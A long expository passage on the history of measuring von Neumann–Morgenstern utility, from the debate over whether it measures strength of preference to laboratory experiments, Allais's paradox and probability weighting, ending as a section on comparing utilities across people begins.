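Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to object that they had assumed one preference can be stronger than another, and they called this objection a complete misunderstanding. They had asked the person only which of two prospects she prefers, and anyone can repeat that question and check the answer. Pareto's comparison of transitions would have led to the same interval scale, but they did not think reproducible observations could establish when two transitions are equal.

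Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that the measurement of utility might develop as the measurement of temperature had. At first people could say only that one body was warmer than another. Thermometers then gave an interval scale, and thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero. The comparison fits the kinds of scale involved, but by their own account the temperature scale came from studying how the behavior of different gases agreed. For utility they had only one instrument, the gamble, and nothing to check it against.

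A few pages later, von Neumann and Morgenstern are more careful. Their axioms imply that people average utilities weighted by probability, which economists had often questioned, so they ask whether they have proved too much. They answer that they have "practically defined" numerical utility as whatever can legitimately be averaged this way. In a footnote, they interpret Bernoulli the same way, as having defined utility as the logarithm of a person's fortune, though Bernoulli himself thought he was describing how much money matters to people.

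These passages are hard to reconcile. If utility is defined as what can be averaged, then choosing coffee over the chance device places coffee on a scale made for averaging. Concluding anything from this about the sizes of two preferences, in any earlier sense, requires a further argument. In *Expected Utility Theory*, Mongin (1997) says only that von Neumann and Morgenstern were "perhaps" among those who believed that the new utility measures intensities of preference, and his caution seems right.

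### A bonus for gambling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also asked whether someone might like or dislike taking a chance in itself. They concluded that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated without contradiction within their theory, and admitted that this might sound paradoxical.

One simple way to represent a man's enjoyment of gambling is to add a bonus of 0.05 to the expected utility of any option that involves chance, but this violates the independence axiom. Let $100 have utility 1 and $99 have utility 0.99. A gamble with a 99% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $99 has an expected utility of 0.9999, which the bonus raises to 1.0499. He therefore prefers the gamble to $100 for certain, although it can never pay more than $100 and may pay less. Independence rules this out, because replacing a 1% chance of $100 with a 1% chance of something worse must make the option worse.

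Economists usually hold that a minimally rational person does not choose an option that another one beats in this way. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* says this condition is why there are almost no theoretical models of the utility of gambling, and suggests that the conflict between the condition and a utility of gambling may explain von Neumann and Morgenstern's puzzling remark. In a follow-up, Bleichrodt and Schmidt kept the condition and gave up transitivity instead.

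But a taste for gambling doesn't always break the axioms. A note printed with Royden, Suppes and Walsh's *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (1959) distinguishes love of risk from love of danger. Someone who plays Russian roulette, and so prefers a higher chance of a bad outcome to a lower one, is a counterexample to the hypothesis that people maximize expected utility, but the gambling studied in the article is not. A person can accept or refuse gambles very readily and still have a VNM utility function, as long as the utilities of the outcomes account for this readiness without a separate liking or dislike of gambling itself. The later dispute depends on this kind of attitude to risk, which the axioms permit.

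### The old utility and the new

Moscati's history of utility measurement covers the first round of the American debate, from 1947 to April 1950. Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, both at Chicago, supported expected utility theory, as did Jacob Marschak of the Cowles Commission, a research group in mathematical economics. Samuelson and William Baumol rejected it. Moscati finds that all five nevertheless treated the function in the expected utility formula as interchangeable with the utility that earlier economists had used for choices without risk.

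If von Neumann–Morgenstern utility also measures how strongly a person feels about sure things, the theory implies that those feelings determine every choice she makes between gambles. Anyone who believes that two people can feel the same about money and still differ in their willingness to take risks would then have to reject the theory.

The assumption also has odd consequences for people who buy lottery tickets. Suppose a man pays $10 for a 1% chance of winning $800. If he wins, he is $790 richer; otherwise he is $10 poorer. If he maximizes expected utility and prefers to buy, gaining $790 must add more than 99 times as much utility as losing $10 would take away. But $790 is only 79 times $10, so his utility per dollar is higher above his present wealth than below it, which is the reverse of what Bernoulli assumed. To explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets,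 Friedman and Savage in 1948 drew a utility curve that flattens, then steepens over a middle range of incomes, then flattens again.

Under the interchangeable reading, this curve implies that additional dollars matter increasingly to people as they move up through the middle range. That may be true for some, if the prize would lift them into a different way of life, but buying a lottery ticket is rather weak evidence of it. If the curve only summarizes how people choose between gambles, it doesn't imply that additional dollars matter more to them.

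Between mid-April and early May 1950, Samuelson wrote three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but by 1952 he firmly supported the theory. Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, reconstructs the change from Samuelson's correspondence with Savage, Marschak and Friedman. The exchange also led Savage to revise his own reasons for supporting the theory. Accepting the axioms, however, did not commit Samuelson or anyone else to a view about what the utility numbers measure, since one can think that a sensible person's choices obey the independence axiom and still deny that they reveal how strongly she prefers anything.

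Friedman and Savage published a second joint paper in 1952, on the expected utility hypothesis and the measurability of utility. They wanted economists to judge the hypothesis by how well it predicts the choices it is meant to cover. Because direct evidence was scarce, they argued that the appeal of the axioms as rules for sensible choice was indirect evidence for the hypothesis. Judging the hypothesis by its predictions does not require its utility function to measure what Jevons meant by utility.

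Daniel Ellsberg explicitly distinguished the index that Jevons and Alfred Marshall had used for riskless options from the index that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from risky ones. He did so in a 1954 article, *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*, which he adapted from part of his Harvard undergraduate thesis on von Neumann and Morgenstern. He suspected that rival theories, which describe a gamble by the average and the spread of its payoffs, might predict choices just as well, so he did not intend the distinction as a defense of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

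The two indexes must rank sure outcomes in the same order. A sure outcome is also a lottery, so if Anna prefers cake to ice cream, cake gets the higher number on both. According to Mongin, everyone in the controversy accepted this. They disagreed about whether the indexes must also agree on ratios of differences.

Baumol also accepted the theory once he stopped taking it to be about intensity of preference. He called his 1958 paper *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*. The index is cardinal because it is unique up to positive affine transformations, and ordinal because it is used to rank lotteries.

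### Ann and Bob

We can distinguish the indexes with an example involving two people, Ann and Bob, and three sums of money. Suppose that strength of preference is a real quantity, v, and that v($0) = 0 and v($100) = 1 for both people.

For Ann, going from nothing to $50 is as big an improvement as going from $50 to $100, so v($50) = 0.5. She is also cautious about chance, and she ranks gambles by the average of √v. For Bob, the first $50 is a much bigger improvement than the second, and v($50) = 0.71. He is neither cautious about chance nor drawn to it, and he ranks gambles by the average of v itself.

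We now ask each of them which chance p of $100, with nothing otherwise, is as good as $50 for certain. Ann's answer solves

p·√1 + (1−p)·√0 = √0.5,

so p is about 0.71. Bob's answer solves p·1 + (1−p)·0 = 0.71, so p is 0.71 as well.

| | $0 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's strength of preference, v | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob's strength of preference, v | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| VNM utility of both, u | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

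Asking Ann and Bob about more gambles will not distinguish them. Both score any lottery over $0, $50 and $100 as 0.71 times the chance of $50 plus the chance of $100, so they agree about every such lottery. Adding other sums does not help either. Suppose Ann's strength of preference rises in proportion to the money, so that v(x) = x/100, while Bob's rises with its square root, so that v(x) = √(x/100). Both have u(x) = √(x/100), so they make the same choice between any two lotteries with prizes from $0 to $100.

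Ann and Bob would answer Alt's question about improvements differently. Ann would say that $50 splits the improvement from $0 to $100 into equal halves, and Bob would say $25. Yet both would say that $25 for certain is as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100. Bob accepts $25 because he wants it half as much as $100, while Ann accepts it because she would rather avoid the gamble.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's estimate from a fifty-fifty gamble is therefore right for Bob but wrong for Ann. Both prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss between $0 and $100, so we would infer that the first $50 is a larger improvement than the second, but for Ann the two improvements are equal. The inference can even pick the smaller improvement as the larger one. For Carol, v($50) = 0.2, so the second $50 is four times as big an improvement as the first. If she is cautious enough to average v raised to the power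 0.215, then her u($50) is also 0.71, and she turns down the coin toss too.

These cases follow a general pattern. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, and let a person rank lotteries by the average of φ(v). She ranks lotteries by the expected value of a function on outcomes, so she satisfies all four axioms, and her VNM utility is

u(x) = φ(v(x)).

Her choices determine u, apart from its zero and unit. But for any v that ranks the outcomes in the same order as u, some increasing φ, the attitude to chance, turns v into u. We can therefore make v as flat or steep as we like and adjust φ to compensate.

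The uniqueness theorem covers only functions whose averages rank a person's lotteries. Ann's v is not one of them, although by hypothesis it correctly gives the sizes of her preferences, so differences in u need not match those sizes. Mongin reconstructs why the contrary view seemed plausible. If a person prefers a coin toss between the best and the worst of three outcomes to the middle one, then the difference in u between best and middle exceeds the difference between middle and worst. This is true on every scale that represents her choices, so it doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit. On this reasoning, it must therefore describe her intensity of preference.

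We could also keep Ann's v as the index and change how we average. Averaging √v and then squaring the result gives a kind of mean of v that is lower than the ordinary one whenever the prizes differ. For a 0.71 chance of $100 it gives 0.5, which equals v($50), as it should. Montesano (1985), in *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion*, argues more generally that each kind of mean goes with its own utility index. The harmonic mean, for example, goes with −1/u. He attributes the cardinality that von Neumann and Morgenstern announced to their use of the arithmetic mean. Bernoulli's rule already had two such descriptions, as an arithmetic mean of logarithms and as a geometric mean of fortunes.

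### The fallacies in *Games and Decisions*

*Games and Decisions*, a 1957 textbook by the mathematician Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, lists common mistakes about utility. One is to infer that a change is more strongly preferred because its utility difference is larger. On the scale Ann and Bob share, the step from $0 to $50 is 0.71 and the step from $50 to $100 is 0.29. A reader who concluded from this that Ann prefers the first change more strongly would be making that mistake.

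Another mistake is to explain a preference by the utilities. We gave the sure ice cream a higher utility than the lottery because Anna prefers it, so its higher utility doesn't explain her preference. Luce and Raiffa are right about this, though Anna can still use her utilities to work out a complicated choice from simpler ones.

They also warn against allowing for risk twice. The coin toss between $0 and $100 and the sure $25 each have an expected utility of 0.5 for Ann. The toss will give her a utility of either 0 or 1, but that spread is no reason for her to prefer the $25, even if she is cautious. We found the utility of $25 by asking which gamble she considers exactly as good, so her answer already reflects her caution. If she preferred the $25 to the coin toss, the utility of $25 would be above 0.5.

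The list also includes a warning about comparing different people's utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had said repeatedly that they offered no basis for such comparisons.

### Whether v means anything

An ordinalist can reply that the story of Ann and Bob assumes what it is meant to show. We were told that Ann's v($50) is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.71, but they choose alike in every situation the theory covers. If nothing else could reveal the difference, it is hard to see what the difference is. Robbins's paintings raised the same problem.

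The reply is serious, but it does not support the claim that u measures strength of preference. If v has no meaning, u does not measure it. One could still stipulate that "strength of preference" means differences in u. No choice could refute that stipulation, and some economists may have wanted nothing more. But under it, we can no longer explain Ann's refusal of a gamble by how strongly she wants the prizes, because those strengths are now a summary of what she refuses. Bernoulli's judgment that 1,000 ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man would also not follow from anyone's choices between gambles.

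If we accept other evidence, such as people's own comparisons of improvements, then we can detect the difference between Ann and Bob, and how u and v are related in actual people becomes an empirical question. The example shows that choices between lotteries, even perfectly consistent ones, do not determine v. It gives no reason to think that v exists or that many people resemble Ann. Perhaps everyone is like Bob, and u and v always agree except for the choice of zero and unit, but we would have to discover that by studying people because it doesn't follow from the axioms.

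Mongin explains that v enters the theory only if one adds an axiom that preference differences are meaningful, which produces a second function with its own interval scale. Making that function agree with u requires another axiom, such as one stating that whenever an outcome lies halfway between two others in strength of preference, the person is indifferent between it and a coin toss between those two. Bob meets this condition, but Ann does not.

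A defender of the extra axiom might argue that Ann's caution must come from something she cares about that our description of her outcomes leaves out. Perhaps regret makes ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $50 worse for her than simply having nothing. Suppose this outcome has strength −0.71 on her scale. Then a 0.71 chance of $100 has an average strength of 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × (−0.71), or about 0.5, which equals v($50). With the regret included in the outcome, Ann averages v just as Bob does.

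The redescription is legitimate if she really would feel that regret. But we got −0.71 by working backwards from her answer, and we could have done the same for any other answer. Splitting Maurice's outcomes had the same problem. Without separate evidence about her regret, the defender has not shown that u measures v, because he chose the values of v to make them match.

Maurice Allais, a French economist and the theory's main opponent in the early 1950s, wanted the theory to separate strength of preference from attitude to risk. Mongin describes a later model that Allais's followers adopted for this purpose, in which people weight probabilities. For example, Dan has Ann's strengths of preference but treats a chance p of a better prize as if it were p². He also gives 0.71 as his indifference probability for $50, because 0.71² is about 0.5.

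Dan's choices differ from Ann's and Bob's when we ask about other gambles. Suppose one option is a coin toss between $50 and $100, and the other is an 85.4% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Ann and Bob find these equally good, since both have an expected utility of 0.854. Dan treats the coin toss as a sure 0.5 plus a half chance of another 0.5, which he values at 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. He values the other gamble at 0.854², or about 0.73, so he strictly prefers it. This breaks independence, because each option is an equal mix of $100 and one of two things he considers equally good.

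So choices between gambles can distinguish Dan from Ann, but not Ann from Bob. Even in the kind of theory Allais preferred, removing the probability weights might leave a utility function equal to v, or some φ(v) that contains further caution. His followers have to assume that the weights account for all of a person's attitude to risk.

In 1997 Mongin called the view that u does not measure preference differences standard doctrine. The economist John Harsanyi was the prominent dissenter. He held that VNM utilities measure a person's true preference differences, and he relied on this when he connected expected utility with utilitarianism. Moscati lists a further question, whether a utility function corresponds to anything in the mind, among the questions about expected utility that have since divided economists and philosophers.

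## Measuring utility in the laboratory, and changing the reference outcomes, 1948–1985

Ann and Bob differ in how strongly they want things, but each gives consistent answers about gambles, which is all the axioms require. We can therefore test whether a real person has a VNM utility function without settling what its numbers mean. We measure her utilities against one pair of reference outcomes, then against another, and check whether the ratios of utility differences agree.

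Friedman and Savage proposed a cross-check of this kind in their 1948 article on insurance and lottery tickets. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, works through it with four sums of money. We set the utility of $500 at 0 and of $1,000 at 1. A man is indifferent between $600 for certain and a 0.6 chance of $1,000 with a 0.4 chance of $500, so $600 has utility 0.6. He is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 0.2 chance of $10,000 with a 0.8 chance of $500, so $10,000 has utility 1/0.2 = 5. We then make $500 and $10,000 the reference outcomes and ask him what chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, is as good as $600 for certain. On the old scale, the utility of $600 is 0.6/5 = 0.12 of the way from that of $500 to that of $10,000, so he should answer 0.12. If he answers 0.3, no utility function fits all three answers.

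This version of the check keeps the worse reference outcome at $500 throughout, so it can miss people who violate the axioms. Dan, who treats a chance p of the better prize as if it were p², would pass it. His indifference probabilities are the square roots of the ratios they should equal, and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. If he answered 0.6 and 0.2, he would also answer 0.12, which is their product.

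To catch Dan, we have to move the worse reference outcome. With $0 and $100 as the reference pair, Dan, Ann and Bob all give 0.5 for $25 and 0.707 for $50. We then replace $0 with $25 and ask about $50 again. The earlier answers predict

(0.707 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.41,

and Ann and Bob do say 0.41. For Dan, $50 is one third of the way from $25 to $100, so he needs a chance whose square is one third, and he says 0.58.

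### Poker dice at Harvard

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician who had worked with Friedman and Savage during the war, wanted to try measuring people's utility. He and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran the experiment at Harvard from February to May 1949. They published the results in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951).

Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard each gambled with a dollar that the experimenters gave them at the start. A card showed a poker dice hand, such as 66431 (a pair of sixes), and a sum of money. The players knew the odds and could accept or refuse the bet. A player who accepted rolled five dice. He won the sum on the card if his roll beat the hand and lost 5 cents if it didn't. A player who refused won and lost nothing.

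Mosteller and Nogee set u($0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1. If a chance P of winning a sum M makes the bet exactly as good as refusing it, then

0 = P·u(M) + (1 − P)·(−1), so u(M) = (1 − P)/P.

A hand that a player can beat one time in three therefore identifies the sum whose utility is 2. Seven hands, with winning chances from about 67% down to just under 1%, identified the sums with utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101. The experimenters fixed the chance and varied the money because they thought most people understand amounts of money better than probabilities.

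In the axioms, indifference is a definite judgment, but players who saw the same bet several times sometimes took it and sometimes refused it. Mosteller and Nogee adopted a method from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had studied how people compare stimuli such as lights of different brightness, and counted a player as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. So the curve describes a player's tendencies over some months, and any single choice can differ from them.

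Mosteller and Nogee obtained curves for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be averse to risk, and the Guardsmen tended to seek it. They then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, in which a player faced two hands at once and won more for beating both than for beating only the weaker one. The predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". Friedman and Savage took the experiment as grounds for "mild optimism" about expected utility, while Allais and Ellsberg doubted that we could learn much from it about larger decisions.

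Mosteller and Nogee's experiment also didn't fully test whether people's choices were consistent. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, pointed out that anyone who switches from refusing to accepting a bet at some sum will yield a number, whether or not the numbers form an interval scale. If four outcomes get the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the experimenter has to check that the person's choices treat the three steps as equal. Mosteller and Nogee checked some predictions but didn't specify which, so it is hard to say what a success would have shown.

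Davidson and colleagues also objected that almost every bet was a choice between gambling and not gambling, so a player's liking or dislike for taking part would distort all his utilities. Their other objection was that the formula assumes a stated chance of one third carries a weight of exactly one third in the player's decision. One could equally assume that utility is proportional to money and use the same choices to work out how much weight he gave the stated chances.

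### A die without a favourite side

Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes were philosophers at Stanford, and Sidney Siegel was finishing a doctorate there in psychology. For their own experiment in 1954, they wanted a chance event that each person treated as equally likely to happen or not, and they did not want to assume that a fair coin would qualify. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that wins 13 cents on heads and loses 7 on tails, and the reverse. If he prefers one bet, heads and tails don't have equal weight for him.

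In the pilot studies, Davidson and colleagues tried a coin, odd and even numbers on a die, and two coins that either matched or didn't, and each time most people favoured one outcome. They finally had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All nineteen students in the main experiment were indifferent between the two syllables, to within a cent. The experimenters alternated three such dice with different syllables, because after ZOJ had come up three times in a row, most people thought it less likely to come up again.

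A true half chance makes it possible to leave the size of the probability out of the calculation. Suppose a student is indifferent between a gamble that pays x on ZOJ and y on ZEJ and a gamble that pays z on ZOJ and w on ZEJ. The halves cancel, leaving u(x) + u(y) = u(z) + u(w), or

u(x) − u(z) = u(w) − u(y).

A single choice between gambles thus shows how two differences in utility compare. Alt had wanted people to make such comparisons by judging directly which improvement was greater. Davidson and colleagues inferred them from people's bets, as Ramsey had suggested.

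They gave losing 4 cents the value −1 and winning 6 cents the value 1, and looked for the sums with values −5, −3, 3 and 5. To find the sum worth −3, for example, they varied a loss c until an even chance of winning 6 cents or getting c was as good as losing 4 cents for certain. Then (1 + u(c))/2 = −1, so u(c) = −3. They used c to find the sum worth 3, and used both to find the sum f worth −5.

They could then test the scale by looking for c again. The values of 6 cents and f add up to −4, so a gamble between them should be as good as a gamble between losing 4 cents and c. If a different loss balanced the two gambles, the student had no utility function of the required kind. After finding the sum worth 5, they ran three more such checks.

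The students had signed up for jobs such as stapling at a dollar an hour, and they received two dollars to gamble with instead. They chose between amounts in whole cents, so each point on a student's curve is known only to within a range. For the first student in the report, the sum with a utility of −3 was a loss of 10 to 11 cents, and the sum with a utility of 5 was a gain of 14 to 18 cents. If his utility had been proportional to money, these would have been a loss of 14 cents and a gain of 26 cents.

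Fifteen of the nineteen passed every check. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay and two were tense and aware of choosing erratically. Davidson and colleagues measured eight of the successful students again a few days or weeks later. In 48 comparisons between sessions, the new range for a sum overlapped the old one 42 times, including 23 exact matches.

This is the best early evidence that some people's choices produce an interval scale, and Luce and Raiffa called the experiment "the most elegant in the area". But the checks were fairly lenient. Errors accumulated because each sum helped determine the next, and one student's sum worth 5 could lie between 10 and 23 cents. A student passed when the range from the check contained the original range, so wider ranges made it easier to pass. For about a third of the students, the experimenters also had to move the first estimate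 of c, usually by a cent, to allow for a possible taste for or against gambling.

They also left out every check in which one option was a sure sum, and they measured utility with only one probability. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the students' utility curves would have been the same with other probabilities, or when they compared a gamble with a sure sum.

In a smaller part of the experiment, Davidson and colleagues used the utilities they had found to work out how much weight each student gave to a different event, a four-sided die landing on a given face. Five of the seven students they tested gave consistent answers. For four of these five, the weight was below the true chance of 0.25, and the average for the five was about 0.21.

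### Sailors, students and the utility of gambling

A utility curve should also predict choices that were not used to draw it. Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, tested this with eight sailors from Moffett Field air base. In two sessions, each sailor chose between pairs of even-chance gambles on seven sums, from a loss of 39 cents to a gain of 42 cents. Every choice implied that one utility difference was at least as large as another, and for most sailors no curve satisfied all these inequalities. Suppes and Walsh multiplied the larger side of each inequality by the smallest factor that made the whole set consistent. The factor ranged from 1.0, for a sailor whose choices were already consistent, to 1.9. With a factor of 1.9, a sailor may choose the smaller of two utility differences even when the other is nearly twice as large.

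They then used the curves to predict 560 choices in later sessions, and got 306 right and 222 wrong, with 32 ties. Predicting that a sailor would take the gamble with the higher average payoff gave 257 right and 191 wrong, with 112 ties. Excluding ties, the curves were right 58% of the time and the average payoffs 57%, so most of the gain came from having fewer ties. The curves did better when the difference between the options exceeded the sailor's own factor, with 128 predictions right and 53 wrong.

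Suppes, Walsh and the mathematician Halsey Royden tried to measure the utility of gambling in the same sailors and eight Stanford students. *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* defines this as the sure sum a person finds as good as an even-chance gamble, minus the gamble's average payoff. If someone finds 3 cents as good as an even chance of 10 cents or nothing, which pays 5 cents on average, the gamble has a utility of −2 cents for her. The experimenters measured this utility for 27 gambles per person and mapped how it varied with the average and spread of the payoffs.

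No one disliked every gamble, and only two people, both students, liked every one. Many of the sailors liked gambles that would lose money on average, as long as the spread was moderate. One sailor was indifferent between losing 2 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 4 cents or losing $5. The maps predicted the sailors' choices better than average payoffs did, but predicted the students' choices worse. The experimenters left out three students because they always went by the average payoff. For the sailors, the ordinary utility curves predicted choices better than the maps did.

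Marschak pointed out to the experimenters that everyone who maximizes expected utility has such a map, so the quantity on it was not the "specific utility of gambling" that von Neumann and Morgenstern could not fit into their theory. Ann and Bob both find $25 as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, so this gamble has a utility of −$25 for each of them, although neither attaches any value to gambling itself. To find a specific utility of gambling, an experimenter would have to show that a person's attitude to sure sums doesn't fit the curve produced by her choices between gambles. The evidence that choices change near certainty came from other experiments.

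### Allais's two choices

Allais had published his best-known example in 1953. Stated in dollars, it consists of two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, where each gamble otherwise pays nothing.

Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, reports that Allais and several later researchers found that people most often take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Let nothing and $5 million be the reference outcomes, with values 0 and 1, and let x be the utility of $1 million. The first preference implies x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. The second implies 0.10 > 0.11x, so x is less than 10/11, and no value of x fits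 both choices.

The two pairs differ only in what happens in 89% of cases. In the first pair, both options then give $1 million, and in the second, both give nothing. By independence, this shared outcome shouldn't affect the choice. Machina suggests that it does because people become more cautious about one branch of a gamble when the other branch is better. For example, getting nothing is harder to accept when the other branch would have given $1 million.

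Savage made the common choices when he first saw the problem, but after thinking about it he concluded that he had made a mistake. Other defenders of the theory expected people to correct themselves in the same way once they understood the argument for independence. Machina cites three experiments in which people read written arguments for and against expected utility after choosing. None found that most of those who changed their minds moved towards the theory.

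In a version of another of Allais's examples, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, 80% of respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 4,000 has a utility of 1, the majority's first choice implies a utility above 0.8 for 3,000, and its second implies one below 0.8. Asking about a sure sum therefore gives a higher utility than asking about a chance of the same sum.

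### Curves that change with the question

Economists mostly stopped measuring utility in the 1960s. An exception was a 1964 study in which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Marschak asked two Yale students for the lowest prices at which they would sell various gambles. Moscati reports that the students' behaviour came closer to expected utility as they gained experience. When interest revived in the 1970s, many researchers wanted to advise people on real decisions and needed to know whether the choice of questions affected the answers.

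Machina describes a standard procedure that assigns the value 0 to nothing and 1 to some large sum M. The interviewer asks which sure sum the person finds as good as a half chance of M, and gives that sum the value ½. He then asks the same question about a half chance of this new sum to find the sum with value ¼, and continues in the same way. He could instead use a 0.9 chance each time and find the sums with values 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If the person satisfies the axioms, all the points will lie on one curve, whichever chance he uses.

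Uday Karmarkar, from 1974 on, and Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville, in the early 1980s, found that questions with higher probabilities tended to produce higher utility curves. McCord and de Neufville listed this among the drawbacks of the usual methods in their 1986 paper *Lottery Equivalents*. They also objected that each answer is used in the next question, so an early bias can grow, and that the questions keep changing the range of outcomes and the reference points.

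They proposed comparing gambles with other gambles rather than with a sure thing. For Anna's ice cream, we could ask what chance r of cake is as good to her as a 0.5 chance of ice cream, with hunger otherwise in both cases. Setting the expected utilities equal gives 0.5·u(ice cream) = r, so we divide her answer by 0.5. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she answers 0.4, and we again get 0.8. In the standard gamble, we ask for the chance of cake that is as good as ice cream for certain, so someone who places a special value on certainty would give answers to the two questions that imply different utilities.

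John Hershey, Howard Kunreuther and Paul Schoemaker had reported in 1982 that the results also depended on whether people named a sure sum or a probability, whether the outcomes were gains, losses or a mixture, and whether people imagined taking on a risk or getting rid of one. An interviewer has to choose between these options, but under the axioms, none of these choices should affect the results. Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, describes a change from confidence in the 1950s to scepticism about the measured utilities from the mid-1970s on.

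### What the stated probability stands for

Many of these failures have a common explanation if people give a stated probability p some other weight w(p) when they choose. Suppose someone's indifference probability for x is p. If she weights probabilities, the utility of x is not p but

u(x) = w(p).

Her answer is then a ratio of utility differences only after we have converted it.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for gains:

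w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, w(p) = p and there is no distortion. They estimated a median γ of 0.61 from the choices of 25 graduate students. At p = 0.90, the numerator is 0.90^0.61, or about 0.938. The sum in the brackets is 0.938 + 0.245 = 1.183, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.318. The weight is therefore 0.938/1.318, or about 0.71. If someone who answers 0.90 fits this formula, their utility for the outcome is about 0.71 rather than 0.90.

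| Indifference probability she states | Utility if γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

The formula raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Going from 99% to certainty adds 0.09 to the weight, much more than a 1% increase adds in the middle of the scale, which helps to explain why people give so much weight to a sure thing. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, the formula allows both majority choices if the utility of 3,000 pounds is between about 0.61 and 0.90 times the utility of 4,000.

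Friedman and Savage's cross-check also fails when people weight probabilities this way. Suppose someone with γ = 0.61 gives the same two answers as before, 0.6 for $600 and 0.2 for $1,000. The weights are 0.47 and 0.26, so in utility $600 is 0.47 × 0.26, or about 0.12, of the way from $500 to $10,000. The probability that has a weight of 0.12 is only about 0.044, so that is the answer she would give. An interviewer who didn't know about her weights would have expected 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, which is nearly three times as much.

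The same weights make a utility curve depend on the probability in the questions. If someone's utility is proportional to money between $0 and $100, her utility for $71 is 0.71. With these weights, she finds a 0.9 chance of $100 as good as $71, so an interviewer who uses 0.9 gives $71 a utility of 0.90. An interviewer who repeatedly uses half chances gives it about 0.80. Karmarkar, as well as McCord and de Neufville, also found that higher probabilities gave higher curves.

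McCord and de Neufville's own method, which compares two gambles, would also mismeasure her utility, because her weights for middling probabilities are distorted too. She would find a 0.5 chance of $71 as good as about a 0.265 chance of $100, and dividing 0.265 by 0.5 gives a utility of 0.53. Their method therefore understates her utility by almost as much as the standard gamble overstates it.

One could correct each person's answers with the formula, and the correction is large enough to matter where people rely on the numbers, as in standard gambles on states of health. But 0.61 is a median from one small group, and individuals differ. The students in Davidson and colleagues' study gave a one-in-four chance a weight of about 0.21, where the formula gives 0.29. Estimating each person's weights along with her utilities would be better, though this takes more questions and each answer contains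 some error.

### Failures that weighting does not explain

Hershey and Schoemaker devised a test in 1985 that even people who weight probabilities should pass. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes four experiments in which people answered two linked questions.

*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* compares people's answers to two versions of the same question. Someone might first say that $80 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of $200. Later the interviewer offers her the $80 and asks what chance of $200 would be just as good. She should say 50%. She gives a 50% chance the same weight both times, whatever that weight is, so it cannot make her answers differ.

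The answers differed systematically. Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that people who have to name a probability start to treat the sure sum as something they already own. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain $120 at the risk of losing $80, and people who especially dislike losses will ask for better odds. If that is right, the sure outcome in a standard gamble acts as a reference point, in addition to the two reference outcomes that set the scale.

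Later work has also questioned whether probability weighting explains the failures near certainty. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) had people compare gambles with other gambles and found that expected utility held up well except near certainty, where it failed for about 40% of them. They therefore rejected prospect theory's probability weighting in favour of a direct preference for certainty. An interviewer could presumably still use the standard gamble with the other 60%, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern intended.

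Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that fluctuating preferences can also produce the appearance of weighting in the simple gambles that interviewers usually use. Imagine someone who always maximizes expected utility, but whose utility for money is x² half the time and the cube root of x the other half. She values a 0.1 chance of $100 at about $32 with the first utility and 10 cents with the second, an average of about $16. She values a 0.9 chance at about $95 and $73, an average of about $84. An interviewer who assumed one fixed utility, proportional to money, would conclude that she treats 0.1 as 0.16 and 0.9 as 0.84, although she never distorts a probability. Mosteller and Nogee's players, who accepted a bet on one day and refused it on another, may have been like this.

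## Comparing and adding utilities across people, 1953 onward

Even a flawless measurement of someone's utilities concerns only that person. Suppose Mia and Leo have to choose a holiday together. Both satisfy the axioms, and an interviewer has found how each of them values three options:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leo | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0 |

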